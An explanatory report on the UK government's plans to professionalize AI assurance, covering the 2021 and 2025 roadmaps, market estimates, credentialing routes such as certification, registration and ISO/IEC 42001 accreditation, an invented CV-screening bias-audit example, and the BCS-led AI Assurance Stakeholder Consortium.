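# The UK government's plans to professionalize the AI assurance market

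## What AI assurance is and why the government wants a profession for it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy and works as intended. For example, an employer considering buying software that shortlists job applicants may want to know whether it favours men over women. The employer can test the software, take the developer's word for it, or rely on an outside firm's check. Since 2021 the UK government has tried to build a market of such firms, and since September 2025 it has planned a profession for the people who do the checking. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, began the programme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it until the department was abolished in July 2026.

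### The accounting model

The idea of assurance comes from accounting, where an independent firm examines a company's books so that other people can rely on them. The extended version of CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) adopts the five elements that accountants require of an assurance engagement. An engagement needs three parties: a responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination; a practitioner, who examines it; and a user, who relies on the result. The practitioner must be able to identify the subject matter and evaluate it consistently against benchmarks, called criteria. There must be enough evidence, and it must be relevant and reliable. Finally, the practitioner gives the user a conclusion about the assurance obtained.

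With the shortlisting software, the developer is the responsible party, an auditing firm is the practitioner and the employer is the user. The subject matter might be the software's ranking of candidates, and the criterion might be a maximum gap between the rates at which it shortlists equally qualified men and women. The auditor would gather evidence by running the software on several thousand old applications, and the conclusion would be a signed statement of whether the gap stayed within the maximum. CDEI also counted the people a system affects, here the applicants, as users of assurance because they need to understand enough to exercise their rights, though they do not choose the auditor or agree the criteria.

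The analogy with accounting is weakest on criteria. Accountants have settled standards, but CDEI observed in 2021 that people were carrying out AI "audits" without any commonly accepted ones, which made the work closer to advice and left much to the auditor's judgement. The methods also vary widely. At one end, impact assessments try to anticipate harms that nobody can yet observe, so they depend on expert opinion. At the other, formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. It is useless when the requirement is ambiguous, so no one can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. CDEI doubted that many individuals would master the whole range and expected teams of data scientists, auditors and risk specialists instead, which complicates the idea of a single profession.

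CDEI described assurance as the answer to two problems. The information problem is that organizations need a reliable and consistent way to find out whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is that they must then share the evidence with other people in a form those people can use. An auditor who tests the shortlisting software thoroughly but writes a report that only a statistician can follow has solved the information problem but has not helped the employer. If either problem persists, people may risk harm by trusting a system that does not deserve it, or miss the benefits of one that does by refusing to use it. CDEI called the goal "justified trust", meaning that a system is both trustworthy and trusted.

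Developers know their systems best, but they also have a commercial interest in them. CDEI thought that developers' own checks would often fail to convince anyone, which is the reason for involving outsiders. It also warned of "ethics washing", in which a company commissions only the assessments that make it look good. That warning applies to third-party assurance too, since a company can choose which outside checks to buy.

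### What assurance is not

AI assurance provides information about whether organizations follow the regulations and standards for building and using AI. Firms mostly buy it by choice. In his foreword to the short version of CDEI's roadmap, the minister Chris Philp called it a "market-based complement to more formal regulation". Some regulators also do assurance work themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has teams that assess whether organizations using AI comply with that law. But commercial providers cannot fine anyone or order a system off the market, and their authority depends on whether users believe their conclusions.

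AI assurance is broader than the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of the most advanced AI. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes the two. The Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations that developers conduct, whereas assurance covers the whole chain from development to use. Most of the assurance market exists to check everyday systems, such as recruitment tools and banks' credit models, which the Institute may never examine.

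### From the 2021 roadmap to the 2025 roadmap

CDEI published its roadmap on 8 December 2021 and set six priorities: demand for assurance, a market to meet it, standards, professionalization, regulation and independent research. It hoped for a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years". CDEI wanted to professionalize assurance because customers often need a way to judge the quality of the service they are buying, so somebody has to "check the checkers". It said it was too early to choose how to do this. Accountants, lawyers and product-safety inspectors all had working models, but none fitted a field that mixes so many disciplines. CDEI committed to exploring pilots with the national accreditation body, UKAS, and with professional bodies for computing and accountancy.

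The government had an economic motive from the start. CDEI compared AI assurance to cyber security, an industry that employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. Ministers have since described AI assurance as both a safeguard and an export industry. These aims can conflict, since a market can grow quickly while selling poor checks.

The next major statement of policy came three years later, in November 2024. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) surveyed the market and promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of that year, which would examine professionalization among other options. The roadmap appeared on 3 September 2025, eight months late. In it, DSIT compared certifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms, and decided to begin with people. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which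 is to lay the groundwork for the profession, did not start work until June 2026, four and a half years into CDEI's five-year period.

### The market in 2024

The 2024 report remains the main source of numbers on the industry. In it, DSIT combined four pieces of commissioned research: an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior business leaders, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. The interviewees worked in financial services, in recruitment and human resources, or in connected and autonomous vehicles.

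Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what they produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in). Of these firms, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, 84 were assurance specialists, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The specialists generated about £0.36 billion of the gross value added. DSIT compared the 84 specialists with the 17 in a 2023 government study and inferred rapid growth. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, because the earlier study covered the AI sector as a whole.

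The £1.01 billion figure covers consulting, training and software tools as well as assessments, and includes work by firms that also build AI, so it is larger than the market for independent audits. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, interviewed assurance providers and found services ranging from light-touch advice to checks of a system's full life cycle. In its 2025 roadmap, the government acknowledged that third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market.

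In the same roadmap, the minister, Feryal Clark, wrote in her foreword that the market had "over 524" companies, but a few paragraphs later DSIT wrote that its 2024 analysis had identified an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms. DSIT did not explain the difference. No combination of the four categories of firm adds up to 161, so the smaller number is not the total with one or two categories left out. Probably 524 counts every firm supplying assurance in the UK, including foreign ones, and 161 counts only those based there, though this is a guess from the wording. If it is correct, UK-based firms make up less than a third of the headline figure.

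### Two forecasts for 2035

Forecasts of the market's value in 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three because they estimate different things. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* estimates £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers persist. This projection doesn't depend on new policy, although the UK government's press release *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, which accompanied the 2024 report, made the growth sound like the result of government action.

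The larger figure, £18.8 billion, dates from September 2025 and assumes that the UK overcomes the barriers to widespread adoption of AI. The reasoning is that demand for assurance derives from the use of AI: more systems in use means more systems to check. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast implies growth of about 18% a year for eleven years and the higher one about 30%. DSIT did not show how it arrived at the higher number, and the government was not consistent about its meaning. The foreword to the roadmap has the market "reaching over £18.8 billion", while Clark (2025), announcing the roadmap to the House of Commons on the same day, wrote of "as much as £18.8 billion". One wording makes the figure a floor and the other a ceiling. It is safest to treat it as a scenario for AI adoption, with assurance carried along. (The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, has publicized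 a separate estimate of over £18 billion a year, but that one is for 2030.)

### What became of the other promises

The third-party roadmap was one of several actions that DSIT announced in 2024, and the rest have a mixed record. An AI Assurance Platform was meant to gather guidance, tools and services in one place. Computer Weekly reported its launch on 6 November 2024, the day the market report came out. In the report, however, DSIT was still "seeking to develop" the platform, so the launch version was presumably a first instalment built around existing guidance.

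AI Management Essentials was to be a free self-assessment questionnaire that companies could use to check how they govern their AI. The government hoped to make it a procurement requirement for companies supplying AI to the state. A consultation drew 65 responses, most of them friendly, but respondents found the language too technical for small firms and the questions too uniform for organizations of very different sizes and roles. In the government response to the consultation on DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, dated February 2026, the department said it would not publish the tool or require it in procurement, and would write simpler guidance for small businesses. The assurance market lost potential work as a result. Some respondents had pointed out that the state would need a way to audit suppliers' self-assessments, which third-party firms could have done.

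In 2024, DSIT was developing a Terminology Tool with the US and UK national measurement institutes to translate between the vocabularies of different countries' AI rules. DSIT did not mention the tool in its 2025 roadmap, but it did announce a new £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods of assessing highly capable systems.

### Can buyers tell a good assessment from a bad one?

The argument for a profession depends more on the claim that customers cannot judge what they are buying than on the size of the market. Frontier Economics named information asymmetries as one of four barriers holding the market back. For example, an auditor knows how thorough the work was, but the client sees only the report. This makes it hard for a careful auditor to charge more than a careless one, so careful auditors have less reason to stay careful.

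The 2024 survey partly supports this. Of the business leaders surveyed, 98% knew of risk assessments and 94% knew of performance testing, but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Just 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organization's AI complied with existing UK regulations. Someone who has never heard of a bias audit is unlikely to recognize a good one, but familiarity with a term is weak evidence of judgement, and the leaders who knew of risk assessments may be no better at recognizing a bad one.

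Buyers also have few ways to judge the quality of AI assurance. DSIT found in 2024 that the UK had no quality infrastructure for checking whether assurance products work, and that the relevant technical standards were unfinished. A year later it still called the quality of goods and services on the market "currently unclear". Certificates in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to establish, and no organization with UKAS accreditation issued any.

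The government has relied in both documents on a single figure as evidence that some of the tools are bad. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars had shown to be problematic. The sample was small, at 18 tools according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so the 38% represents seven tools.

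IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* describes the three measures at issue. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. Toolmakers have spread it around the world as an easy automated test of fairness, despite legal and technical criticism. SHAP and LIME are techniques for explaining how an AI system reached a result. They typically explain a single decision, which can mislead anyone trying to understand the whole model. Six of the 18 tools referred to SHAP, LIME or both.

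Kaye and Dixon mostly reviewed tools that governments and multilateral bodies had published or catalogued, including guidance documents and questionnaires, and they counted a tool as faulty even if it only mentioned a suspect measure. DSIT stretched their finding in 2025, when it supported its claim that not all assurance tools "on the market" are effective by saying that as much as 38% of AI governance tools "may utilise" harmful metrics. Kaye and Dixon did not test the commercial audits that British firms sell. They did find that even public bodies with no product to sell had passed on flawed methods, which suggests that buyers cannot rely on an organisation's reputation. In its 2024 report and 2025 roadmap, DSIT cited no study of how often assurance providers reach the wrong conclusion.

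Members of the public in the 2024 focus groups mostly looked for familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks rather than wanting to study how an assessment worked. They also cared who had done the checking. "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff," one participant told the researchers. DSIT pointed to medicine, accountancy and cyber security, where professional bodies train people and uphold minimum standards, as models for a credential that the public could rely on in the same way. But if people who hold the credential do poor work, it will produce the misplaced trust that CDEI set out to prevent.

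## Certifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms

Buyers who cannot judge an assessment for themselves could rely on a credential for the person who did it, the method used or the firm. DSIT's 2025 roadmap compares these three routes but leaves out the certification of AI products, so all three concern the quality of the checkers rather than the AI systems being checked.

### What each route vouches for

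Professional certification, one of two options that focus on people, is a credential for someone who has shown defined knowledge or skill, often by passing an exam. DSIT described it mainly as a chance to develop expertise, and suggested that the government could require accredited trainers to deliver it. This blurs the difference between training and testing. A good course may improve an auditor's work, but a buyer needs evidence that the auditor learned something from it.

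For professional registration, a professional body assesses a person's skills, knowledge and experience and registers those who meet its standards. It usually also requires them to follow a code of conduct. Teachers, dentists and lawyers have to meet standards of this kind. A registered auditor who breaks the code can lose their registration, whereas a certificate may show only that someone once passed an exam.

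Process certification is a quality mark for a method of assurance, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. DSIT's example was a service from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, which also sells testing and certification. BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. It measures bias in line with an international document, ISO/IEC 24027, so that different auditors should get consistent results. The service's method is not yet certified, but DSIT thought that a certificate against ISO/IEC 24027 could one day show buyers that an audit method is replicable.

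A certification body checks companies, products or people, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. In the UK, accreditation is the job of UKAS, which the government appoints but does not run. UKAS also accredits organizations that test and inspect, and DSIT considered whether it could accredit AI assurance firms too.

| Credential | What it vouches for | Who issues it | What it leaves unchecked |
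|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | A person's knowledge or skill at the time of the assessment | A certification body | Whether the person used that skill on a given job |
| Professional registration | A person's skill and experience, usually with a duty to follow a code | The professional body that keeps the register | The employer's methods and incentives |
| Process certification | A method of assurance | A certification body | Whether the method suited the system and the auditor had sound data |
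| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency in stated activities | UKAS | Most individual assessments, and any work outside those activities |

In practice the routes overlap. On 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited the certification body PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). A year earlier DSIT had found no UKAS-accredited organization issuing certificates in AI assurance. PECB's certificates go to individuals, but buyers have reason to trust them because UKAS has checked how PECB awards them. A profession will probably need accredited organizations as well as certified individuals.

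### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes by which an organization governs the AI it builds, supplies or uses. If a vendor of shortlisting software has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, UKAS has checked the certification body and the certification body has checked how the vendor manages its AI, but neither has necessarily tested whether the software favours men.

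An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's management system, not anyone's personal skill. The AIQI Consortium, an international group that works on quality checks for AI, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that this is true even when the holder is a sole trader. It adds that a new company may qualify before it is fully operational, provided its procedures are in place, and that a certificate may cover a single department of a larger organization. A buyer should therefore read a certificate's scope before relying on it.

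Descriptions of the standard often blur these limits. When the certification body ISOQAR gained accreditation, Manufacturing Chemist told manufacturers in *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) they could now get "independent assurance that their AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". UKAS itself described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice, although good management only makes a safe system more likely.

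Accreditation in this area has moved quickly since DSIT's roadmap, when UKAS was still running a pilot. In September 2025 UKAS named seven certification bodies that were close to completing the pilot and said it had twelve more applicants. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to be accredited. At least four more of the seven have followed: ISOQAR, LRQA, TUV UK and NQA. NQA's UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), dated 30 October, lists the standard. The pilot is now over, and UKAS's ordinary operations team handles applications, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

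### The rules for certifiers

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that award these certificates. ISO published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of all kinds of management systems (ISO, 2025). UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TUV UK shows that UKAS uses both standards. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reprinted the requirements of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for its assessors.

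Many of the rules concern independence. A certification body may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits under another name. Whoever decides to grant a certificate must not have taken part in the audit. The body also needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. Each certificate must include a statement that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. A company that wants a mark on its product needs a separate product scheme, although ISO allows that scheme to use the management certificate to avoid repeating tests.

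Each auditor must also have university-level education or training, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The drafters noted that one person may not have every competence the work demands, so they let a team supply some jointly. They also let lead auditors count information security audits in place of AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, presumably because few people had yet audited an AI management system.

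Getting access to confidential material, such as source code or raw data, is a common difficulty in AI audits. Before starting, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any such material. If the body cannot do an adequate audit without it, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead.

### A CV-screening example

An invented case shows how the routes differ. A vendor's CV-screening tool has selected 150 of 500 male applicants and 90 of 500 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A low ratio calls for an explanation, but it does not prove discrimination, since the applicants may differ in their qualifications.

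The vendor hires an auditor and supplies 200 records of its own choosing. The tool selected 30 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women in these records, a ratio of 0.93, and the auditor reports no concern. The arithmetic is correct, but the records are unrepresentative. Among the 800 applicants the auditor never saw, the tool selected 30% of the men and 15.5% of the women, a ratio of about 0.52. If the auditor had drawn 100 women at random, the chance that the tool had selected 28 or more of them would have been below 1%. But even a random sample of this size would show a ratio of 0.80 or better roughly one time in ten, so the auditor needed more records as well as control over which ones to examine.

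Professional certification would have helped if it had taught the auditor to ask how the vendor chose the records. Any sensible syllabus would include that, but certification cannot ensure that an auditor asks or that a vendor hands over the remaining records. Registration would have given the auditor more to lose. A code of conduct could forbid auditors from issuing a clean report on data the client selected unless they disclosed the selection. An employer who later saw the full figures could complain to the professional body, but might have been using the tool for a year by then.

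Process certification could have caught the problem most directly, provided the certified method required auditors to draw their own random sample. If the certificate had covered only how selection rates are calculated, the audit would still have complied.

If the audit firm had sought accreditation, UKAS assessors would have reviewed its procedures and might have noticed that it let clients choose the evidence. But assessors see only some of a firm's work and could easily have missed this audit. A rule like the one in ISO/IEC 42006 on withheld material would have made the firm ask about the other 800 records before it began, but that standard covers audits of management systems, not a bias test of one product. The vendor could also have held a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout, because an auditor checking its management system would have asked whether it had a process for assessing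 bias and might never have calculated the ratio.

### Why the government began with people

Buyers cannot see the quality of assurance, so the market needs some signal of it. DSIT chose certification of individuals largely by ruling out the other two options. Standards for methods are too new to certify against, and assurance firms offer such different services that it would be hard to write general requirements for them. DSIT suggested starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other parts of the field.

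The premise about buyers is plausible, but it supports any credible signal equally, whether that signal covers people, methods or firms. Buyers also have to recognize the signal. In 2023 CDEI (later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, or RTAU) studied certification in fields such as aviation, healthcare and sustainability, and RTAU published the findings in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). CDEI found that some sustainability labels had failed because consumers did not know them. It also warned that the least engaged companies may respond only to rules imposed from above. A voluntary credential for AI auditors could face both problems.

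DSIT had better grounds for caution about certifying methods. It acknowledged existing standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and AI cyber security, but few organizations had adopted them. It feared that certificates would imply a consensus that did not exist and make it harder for firms to improve their methods. An auditor cannot assess compliance with BSI's document on bias, ISO/IEC 24027, because it is a technical report, which offers information but sets no requirements. CDEI had also found that more detailed certifications tend to go out of date sooner.

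However, CDEI had also described a way around this, the performance-based requirements used in aviation, which specify a result but not how to achieve it. A certificate for bias audits could require a representative sample and a stated margin of error without prescribing any one measure of fairness. Accountants already have a general standard for assurance work, ISAE 3000. Their professional body, ICAEW, argued in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that auditors can apply it to AI, but left open whether that would be enough.

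To support its concern about cost, DSIT pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. It cited a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer pays to certify each product, whereas an assurance firm could use one certified method for hundreds of clients. The delay is a more serious objection because AI changes a lot in a year, although the principles of sampling will not change as fast as the models.

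Certifiers are already offering AI assurance schemes, although the standards are not yet settled. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI evidently believes it can specify these checks well enough to sell them, even if others in the field disagree with its choices.

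The weakest premise in the case against accrediting assurance firms is that they are too varied. UKAS accredits an organization for particular activities, which can be very narrow. For example, it accredits TUV UK to certify quality management throughout the chemicals industry, but in the wood industry only for makers of doors and windows. It could likewise accredit a firm only to test recruitment software for bias, once somebody had written suitable requirements. The main obstacle is the shortage of standards, which is also DSIT's objection to certifying methods.

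DSIT saw one near-term option for assurance firms, which was to have an accredited body certify their management systems. A buyer would know from this certification that a firm is well run, but would not know much about the quality of a particular bias audit.

Examiners also lack the agreed body of knowledge they need to certify people. If experts disagree about how to test for bias, they will disagree about what a candidate should know. DSIT partly accepted this objection, writing that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It planned to begin with a skills framework and a code of ethics. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses people from a broad field against a common standard of competence and commitment and also recognizes specialisms. AI auditing could be one specialism within AI assurance. The Council's example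 suggests the plan is workable, but DSIT gave no evidence that the Council's work had improved cyber security services.

Certifying people first may also do less for exports, which ministers want assurance to generate. DSIT expected process certification and accreditation to open foreign markets because both use global technical standards, but it didn't claim this benefit for a British profession. CDEI had listed interoperability across borders among the features of successful schemes.

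Certifying people also does not address the poor incentives of the firms they may work for. The auditor in the CV-screening case may have known that the sample was worthless. Perhaps the firm had sold a cheap, fixed-price audit of whatever the vendor sent, and a manager wanted the vendor's business again next year. Certifying the auditor would not change those incentives. Rules for firms, such as the ban on advising certification clients, at least address some of them.

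The best argument for certifying people is that personal judgement matters most while methods are unsettled. An auditor can understand that fairness measures are contested, and that records chosen by the client prove little, before the profession agrees on a correct test. A code of conduct gives the auditor grounds to refuse a manager's request, and the risk of losing registration makes the refusal more credible. Auditors also keep the credential when they change employers, which may suit small firms that cannot afford accreditation. This is a good argument for a register with a working disciplinary process, but a much weaker one for certificates alone. Even a register will not help if the firm can give the job to someone who is not on it.

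## What the new profession is to consist of

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which DSIT launched on 8 June 2026 for an initial term of one year, is responsible for designing the profession. Its leader is BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, a professional body for people who work in computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that the launch coincided with a £200 million fund to help businesses adopt AI. The Consortium is drafting documents for a voluntary profession, so it cannot require anyone to join or any company to buy an audit.

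### The Consortium and its five workstreams

The technologist Emma McGuigan chairs the Consortium, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice-chair. BCS lists five other organizations as founding members: UKAS, BSI, the Chartered Quality Institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, the UK's national measurement institute) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies how data and AI affect society). The Consortium also has two independent experts, computer scientist Wendy Hall and AIQI Consortium chair Adam Leon Smith. The trade association techUK leads a separate Industry Advisory Group. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK said the group would represent the companies that build, buy and deploy AI.

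Several members stand to gain from the result. BCS already registers IT professionals, BSI sells audits and certificates, and UKAS would accredit any certification bodies. Their expertise is a good reason to include them, but each may favour a scheme that gives it a role. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts. The interviewees did not agree on who should certify AI assurance professionals, and many suggested their own organization.

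BCS has published a list of five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | Task | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | Define what practitioners need to know, drawing on fields such as cyber security and internal audit | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | Set standards for behaviour, independence and accountability | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
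| Information access | Map what each type of assurance requires and what prevents access | Requirements on information access |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Compare the UK's approach with those of the EU, the US and others | Recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work abroad |
| Building the profession | Weigh certification against registration, and plan a path to formal recognition | Recommendations on adoption and growth, with a vision paper |

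By early December 2026, halfway through its term, the Consortium did not appear to have published any of these documents, even in draft, or opened a public consultation. techUK scheduled a review for 28 September 2026 to test "the emerging skills and competencies framework" against practitioners' experience (*One year on*, 2026), so some version of the framework probably existed by then. techUK does not seem to have published an account of the discussion.

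### What an auditor needs to know

DSIT studied the skills of AI auditors with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and summarized the results in its 2025 roadmap. All auditors need to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector a system operates in. They must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Governance auditors, who examine how an organization manages its AI, need more leadership and strategic skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. In the CV-screening example, a governance auditor might ask who at the vendor is responsible for bias and what happens when an applicant complains, while a technical assessor would draw the sample and calculate the selection rates.

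DSIT's summary gives neither the method nor the number of people consulted, so it is hard to judge how widely the findings apply. The findings roughly match what Groves and colleagues heard. Their interviewees named technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management as the main areas of expertise. They generally thought one person was unlikely to have all three in depth, and they preferred a team of specialists to a generalist. But specialists also have to understand each other. A lawyer, for example, has to explain what counts as discrimination precisely enough for a data scientist to measure it.

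If a good audit takes a team, a buyer can learn only part of what they need to know from one person's certificate. Groves and colleagues recommended modular certification, with separate tracks for skills such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. Privacy professionals already often start with a general certificate and can add one in a field such as healthcare. However, buyers who already struggle to recognize a good credential would have more credentials to learn about.

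The framework will also need frequent revision. In late 2024 or early 2025, one interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Agents have since become common, so a framework written mainly around predictive tools such as CV screeners would already be out of date.

There is no clear route into the work. DSIT found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. National occupational standards include many of the relevant skills but do not mention AI audit or explain how to combine those skills. The Skills Framework for the Information Age, a regularly updated, industry-led description of digital skills, could be a starting point. A contributor to ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* recommended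 it partly because it is international. BCS already runs a skills programme based on the framework, and the Consortium plans to draw on it too.

### What a code and a register would add

The code of ethics would commit auditors to standards of conduct, which a certificate alone does not do. A register would let employers check who had accepted those standards.

The Consortium has not settled on a register. BCS describes one as the "likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, but the fifth workstream has yet to consider whether certification or registration is better. The first-year deliverable is a process for registration, so the register itself may come later.

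Groves and colleagues found that many practitioners had a strong moral motivation for their work, which should make a code easier to introduce. But they warned that it may weaken when clients want quick or favourable results, and recommended formal accountability as well as an ethical culture. How the profession would punish someone who broke the code is a separate problem.

Experienced auditors may also see no reason to join. One interviewee said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and did not need another certification. If experienced auditors stay away, the credential could mark its holders as beginners, which would defeat its purpose. Another interviewee suggested a separate level for people with experience. That would probably help, provided assessors looked at past audits instead of just counting years in the job.

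### What clients would have to show an auditor

Even a skilled and honest auditor cannot do much without evidence. DSIT describes a range of access, from relevant documents at one end to "white box" access, meaning access to a system's inner workings, at the other. An auditor may need to see:

- a statement of what the system is meant to do and its limits
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
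- the algorithm and its parameters, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves
- records of how staff monitor, update and repair it
- documents on how the organization governs it.

The access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. An auditor of the CV-screening tool could use documents alone to check whether the vendor had a policy on bias, and could use white-box access to investigate why the tool ranked one applicant above another. But the auditor needed only the results for all 1,000 applicants, or a large random sample of them, to find the gap between men and women. The vendor could have provided these without revealing anything about the model. The Consortium's plan to map requirements separately for each type of assurance therefore makes sense.

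Clients may withhold information because they want to protect trade secrets, care more about getting a product out, or don't realize that their system carries risks. If nobody has told them what an audit requires, they may fear handing over too much and exposing their system to attack. Some have never kept the records an auditor would ask for.

DSIT proposed technical, formal and informal remedies. One technical remedy is the secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an auditor can examine a system without taking a copy of it. The AI Security Institute has piloted enclaves for AI evaluation with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy technology. Enclaves could ease worries about confidentiality, but they will not help if the client decides what goes into them. DSIT also cited IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from an international engineers'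 association, and wrote that it "requires" government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards. This overstates the standard's force, because IEEE 7001 is voluntary and binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it.

As a remedy, DSIT chose to pursue best-practice guidelines for firms that commission assurance, based on the Consortium's map. These would help a client who wants a proper audit and doesn't know what to provide, but would do little about one who wants a clean report and has something to hide. For the second kind of client, a rule on withheld evidence in the code of ethics, like the one in ISO/IEC 42006, might work better. The Consortium is working on the code and on information access in separate workstreams, so it would need to connect them.

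### The innovation fund and the measurement centre

DSIT planned to open its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for applications in spring 2026, but no funding round appears to have opened. Instead, in January 2026, DSIT awarded NPL a contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. According to the award notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. In a related notice, DSIT said it held no competition because, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative to NPL.

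NPL called the Centre a "cornerstone" of the Fund and said it would meet the Fund's objectives. The two sums are so close that most of the Fund has probably gone to the Centre, though DSIT and NPL have not published a breakdown. This was still unclear in September, when techUK's programme listed a discussion of what the Fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications". NPL may pass some of the money on. In its invitation to the Centre's official launch on 10 November 2026, it promised details of future funding and support opportunities.

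Small assurance firms benefit more from a competition they can enter than from a contract with one laboratory. In 2024 DSIT ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave over £500,000 to four teams working on ways to audit AI for bias. No single firm has much reason to pay for measurement methods that its competitors could also use, so there is a good case for funding these methods with public money.

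The Centre's plans include methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying its uncertainty. Both matter to ordinary audits. In the CV-screening example, the employer could have seen from a stated margin of error that even a random sample of 200 records was too small. Groves and colleagues also noted that many common measures of AI performance are only weakly related to how systems behave in practice, and asked governments to fund research into which ones are valid. Training people to apply poor measures consistently would not improve audits much.

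### Who is responsible after DSIT

On 22 July 2026, six weeks after DSIT launched the Consortium, a new prime minister abolished the department and divided its work among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance.

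BIST is the most likely sponsor. *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (January 2025) announced that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's "economy-facing" assurance work would move to DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit. BIST is now responsible for policy on AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the AI sector, and NPL listed the BIST official who leads on this policy as the government's keynote speaker at the Centre's launch. This evidence is indirect, and the government does not appear to have confirmed that BIST is the sponsor.

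Kanishka Narayan, who launched the Consortium, remains the minister for AI but in a more senior role, and he now attends cabinet, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him dated 4 September, lists his departments as the Cabinet Office and BIST. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticized this split and argued that one of DSIT's advantages had been its ability to consider AI as a whole.

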